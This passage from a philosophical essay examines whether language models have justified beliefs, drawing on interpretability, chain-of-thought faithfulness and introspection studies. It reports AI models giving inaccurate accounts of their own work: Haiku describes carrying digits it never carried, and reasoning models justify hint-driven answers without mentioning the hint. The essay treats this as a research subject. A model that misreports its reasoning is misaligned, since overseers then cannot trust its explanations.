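For a result with a Lean proof, a reader can run the kernel, print the axioms and compare the formal statement with the one in the manuscript. If these checks succeed, she has an excellent reason to believe that the theorem follows from the axioms, even if she can't follow the proof. That reason doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. But the checks don't show her why the theorem holds or give her any new reason to believe the axioms.

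If a result has no Lean proof, a reader needs either an expert who has read the manuscript or evidence that the model's proofs are usually right. The successful Lean proofs offer some evidence of the model's reliability, but they may be a poor sample if it tends to formalise its easier results. Two manuscripts from the same model can therefore differ greatly in how well they justify a reader's belief. The model could gain the same justification as the reader by running Lean's kernel and relying on its output. This assumes that the model has beliefs to justify, which philosophers dispute.

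### Adding one way and describing another

Language models often give answers without any checked proof. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced the computation through *features*, patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Two routes run side by side:

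- One estimates roughly how large the sum is.
- The other uses only the last digits. It includes a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and favours answers ending in 5.

Together, the routes determine the sum. If the first route narrows it to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no carrying in the computation they traced. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from descriptions people wrote, but had to develop its own way of producing answers. The model may do more than they found, because they report that their tracing method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

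Other models may add in other ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines positions much as we add angles. For example, on a dial with ten marks, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which lands on 5, the last digit of 15. Nobody taught the models this method, and people don't normally describe addition this way.

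Haiku's account describes a good way to add 36 and 59, and a pupil who used it would be justified in believing the answer. The account is wrong only about what the model did. People make similar mistakes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson on how often people invent explanations of their own behaviour.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

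Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this text includes all the reasons for the answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

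In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they biased the prompt by rearranging the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often and justified the choice with arguments about the question. Of 426 such explanations the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias.

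Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it.

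These results come from particular models, the latest from early 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. The researchers also chose the hints because a model might have reason not to mention them. But the results show that a model can write a chain of plausible reasons for an answer it would not have given without a hint that those reasons leave out.

A more direct test is whether a model can predict how strongly its answer depends on stored facts. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false information that contradicted a stored fact, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. They measured the strength of the stored answer and the false one from the models' internal activity, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. The models then saw 30 labelled examples and had to predict the level in new cases. Above-chance predictions seemed to show that a model can detect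 its own internal states.

Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task but let it see only pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome". It did at least as well as the models:

| Accuracy in predicting the strength of | Llama 3-70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3-27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stored answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| The rival answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

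The comparison with the classifier shows that the models could have succeeded without any access to their internal activity. For example, a model might guess that it knows Paris well because Paris is famous. The comparison doesn't show that the models used the same shortcut as the classifier, because the classifier learned from many more examples than they did.

### Detecting an injected concept

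To rule out guesses of this kind, researchers can change a model's internal activity without changing the text it reads. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports such experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activity after it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a pattern that represents bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activity, injected the pattern in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

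Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. A model that wrote "bread" first might have inferred the injection from its own words. He tested nine Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as any, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best point in the network. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result.

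In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply. The model later said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the word, the model said it was intended. Its report therefore depends partly on a trace of its earlier activity, and not only on guesses from the text. That trace can also make the report false, as it did here, since the model hadn't planned to write "bread".

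Several groups have repeated the injection experiment on models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists replications by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by Lederman and Mahowald. It also describes how Rivera and Africa trained models for the task, raising detection to as much as 95.5 per cent and correct identification to 71.2 per cent for concepts that weren't in the training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the effect in Qwen-32B and two larger models. The model's internal probabilities often reflected the injection even when its written answer denied it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, had to identify which of ten positions contained an injected concept, and all three beat the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

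The effect is therefore not peculiar to Claude, but what it shows is less clear. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), earlier studies found that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify what was injected. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models may detect only that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the original test and failed the new one.

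Singh and colleagues concede that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, so failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks introspection. They couldn't test the Claude models, which Lindsey found could copy out a sentence correctly while reporting a concept he had injected over the same words. Those models therefore don't simply mistake an injection for text. But models that also process images can make a similar mistake. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model given a real photograph rarely reported an injected concept as a thought. In one version, it reported the concept as visible in the picture in 69 to 77 per cent of trials.

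A model could score perfectly on these tests without being able to list the premises its beliefs rest on. The injected concept isn't a reason for any of those beliefs, and the prompt tells the model to look for it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, come closer to finding the intermediate steps behind an answer. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, averaging over a thousand texts. They can then read the activity at any point as a short list of words the model is ready to use. They can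 also replace one word's pattern with another's without changing the rest of the activity.

For example, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the answer depended on the intermediate step, and better evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning. The method resembles Lean's printout, except that researchers have to find each premise by experiment and find only those they think to look for.

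The intermediate steps of a calculation also appear in the list. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top in that order, so the model had "21" in a form it could report. The features in Haiku 3.5 suggest that Opus 4.5 may not have been able to report how it got from 4 and 17 to 21. If so, the model can report the result of each step but not the rule that produced it.

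Other information guides a model without appearing in the list. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the list. Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. The same swap changed this answer to 65.

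The question therefore changed what the model could report. This suggests one reason its accounts of its own methods can be wrong. When asked how it found an answer, it may work out a reply on the spot instead of consulting a record of what it did. The evidence is still limited, because the technique detects only concepts that the model expresses as a single unit of text. Exchanging number words also worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the technique misses how it represents them. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that Anthropic's study changed before publication, partly in response to their questions.

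### Whether models tell belief from knowledge

Knowledge differs from belief in that it must be true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tests whether 24 models can make this distinction, using 13,000 questions. In one kind of question, a user states a belief and asks whether she believes it. If she writes that she believes Rome is the capital of France, the correct answer is that she does believe it, even though the belief is false.

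GPT-4o answered such questions correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The newer models in the study were correct 95 per cent of the time when the false belief belonged to a third person, compared with 62.6 per cent when it was the user's own.

This gap makes it unlikely that the newer models lack the concept of a false belief. They may have learned to correct users' mistakes, and do so even when the user has asked something else. Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models have no firm grasp that knowledge requires truth. The benchmark measures how models use the words "believe" and "know" about other people. It doesn't show whether the models themselves have beliefs, since children have beliefs long before they can pass such a test and a system without beliefs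 could pass it.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that it is a category mistake to say language models know things. They start from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief and argue that models lack all three parts. A belief is a mental state of taking something to be true, and they hold that machines have no mental states. In their view, the reasoning a model writes describes how it reached an answer but does not give a reason to think the answer is correct. They also say models have no contact with the facts that make statements true. They propose the word "knowledgeS" for the statistical connections between pieces of text that models have instead.

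Their point about truth seems mistaken, because the traditional definition requires the *statement* to be true, and 36 + 59 is 95 no matter what produced the answer. Whether a model can check its answers against the world is a question about justification.

Krzanowski and Lipińska discuss a proposal by Kassner and colleagues that a model believes a statement if it consistently affirms the statement, its paraphrases and its implications. They also discuss Herrmann and Levinstein's four tests for whether a model's internal representation of truth is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing answers. Krzanowski and Lipińska reply that such tests describe how a system functions, and that this isn't belief. Someone who thinks a belief is just a state with the right function will not accept this reply, and they give her little reason to.

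If function is what matters, the evidence is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues swapped a model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" and asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's for all three, so a single representation served several purposes, as a belief about a country does in a person. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the swap produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

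Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, uses Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. He allows that models have something like animal knowledge but denies them reflective knowledge, because they have no access to the reasons their output is right. In his view, they transmit fairly reliably what people have already justified.

Hila's example of reflective knowledge comes from mathematics. A person may accept that there are infinite numbers of different sizes because mathematicians say so, or may work through the proof. Others can reject the axioms, but they can't deny that the conclusion follows from them. Only someone who understands the proof meets the standard Hila considers highest. Hila accepts that nobody can do this for everything, so people must rely on one another, as long as they check how trustworthy their sources are.

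New theorems are a difficulty for the claim that models only transmit justification. If a model writes a new proof and Lean's kernel accepts it, no person justified the theorem in advance. Hila can answer that the theorem becomes reflective knowledge only when someone understands the proof. That is consistent with his definition, but it implies that a mathematician who trusts Lean for a proof too long to read doesn't have reflective knowledge of the theorem either. She has a good understanding of why Lean is trustworthy, but a model could in principle explain that as well as she can.

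Hila also writes that models would need access to their own representations to evaluate what they know. The injection experiments suggest that some models have a little of this access. But noticing a concept is much less than seeing why an answer is right, as Haiku's account of its addition shows.

### One sum, several verdicts

Take Haiku's answer that 36 + 59 = 95, followed by its statement that it carried the 1. Krzanowski and Lipińska would say that there is no belief here to assess. If we assume for the sake of argument that the model believes both statements, the main views give these verdicts:

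| View | The answer, 95 | The statement about carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Universal scepticism | Not justified | Not justified |
| Foundationalism based on understanding | Justified only if it comes from understanding the sum | Not justified |
| Huemer's and Pryor's foundationalism | Justified if it seems true to the model | Justified if it seems true to the model |
| Coherentism | Justified if it fits the model's other beliefs | Justified on the same condition |
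| Klein's infinitism | Reasons are available, but the belief doesn't rest on them | Only weak reasons are available |
| Wright's entitlement | Needs more than entitlement | Needs more than entitlement |
| Reliabilism | Justified if the method is reliable | Probably not justified |
| Bonjour's requirement | Not justified | Not justified |

Universal scepticism applies to everyone's arithmetic, so it doesn't distinguish machines from people. Wright's notion of entitlement covers what a project takes for granted, such as that one's memory works, so it has little bearing on the sum itself, which we can check. Positism lets a chain of reasons end in an unjustified belief, so it matters whether the model treats 95 as a starting point. The model seems to treat it as a result.

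The remaining views disagree mainly about whether the carrying method can justify the answer. It is a good argument for 95, and the model can produce it on request. For Klein, the *statement* that 36 + 59 = 95 is therefore justified for the model, if the series of reasons continues. But the model's belief doesn't rest on that argument, just as the tennis fan's prediction didn't rest on the good reasons available to her. The carrying method also isn't the model's reason under Black's definition, which requires the person to base one belief on another. Coherentists who care only about whether beliefs fit together can still count the belief as justified, because 95 agrees with the carrying method, with 95 − 59 = 36 and with everything else the model outputs about these numbers.

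The false statement about carrying is a problem for them because it fits very well with textbook accounts of addition, and would still fit if the model had never carried anything. Huemer's view faces the same difficulty if things can seem true to a model at all. Only a view on which justification depends on how beliefs arise clearly separates the two statements. The two routes that produce 95 may well give the right answer for nearly all two-digit sums, while the process that produces descriptions of them gave a false one here and has no evident connection with what it describes.

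Whether a reliabilist counts the answer 95 as justified still depends on how we describe the method that produced it. The method may be extremely reliable if we describe it as "adding two-digit numbers" and much less reliable if we describe it as "adding numbers of any length without writing anything down". This is the generality problem again, but researchers can make progress on it here because they can see which features produced the answer. They can test the same features on thousands of other sums and measure how often the result is right. Nobody can run such a test on the process that led Frege to accept Basic Law V.

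On Sosa's view, the model may have animal knowledge of the sum, if having such features counts as a competence. It doesn't have reflective knowledge based on its account of carrying, because that account is false. A model that had read about the tracing experiments, or had a record of its own scores, could have a better basis for trusting its sums. Bonjour should accept that too, since the model would then have a reason of its own. Similarly, a driver who knows that her fuel gauge has passed inspection has a reason to trust it, even if she doesn't know how it works.

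The verdict can also change if the model writes out the sum before it answers. It can then read back "6 + 9 = 15" and use the carried 1. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the model's reportable patterns harmed its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that it was relying on the written text. Given the hint experiments, we should not assume this in every case, but researchers can test it by altering a written digit and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the written steps are among the model's reasons in Black's sense, and Klein and Bonjour can count the answer as better supported. If we then ask for a reason for 6 + 9 = 15 itself, the model can count up nine from 6, but it then relies on whatever in it produces 7 after 6.
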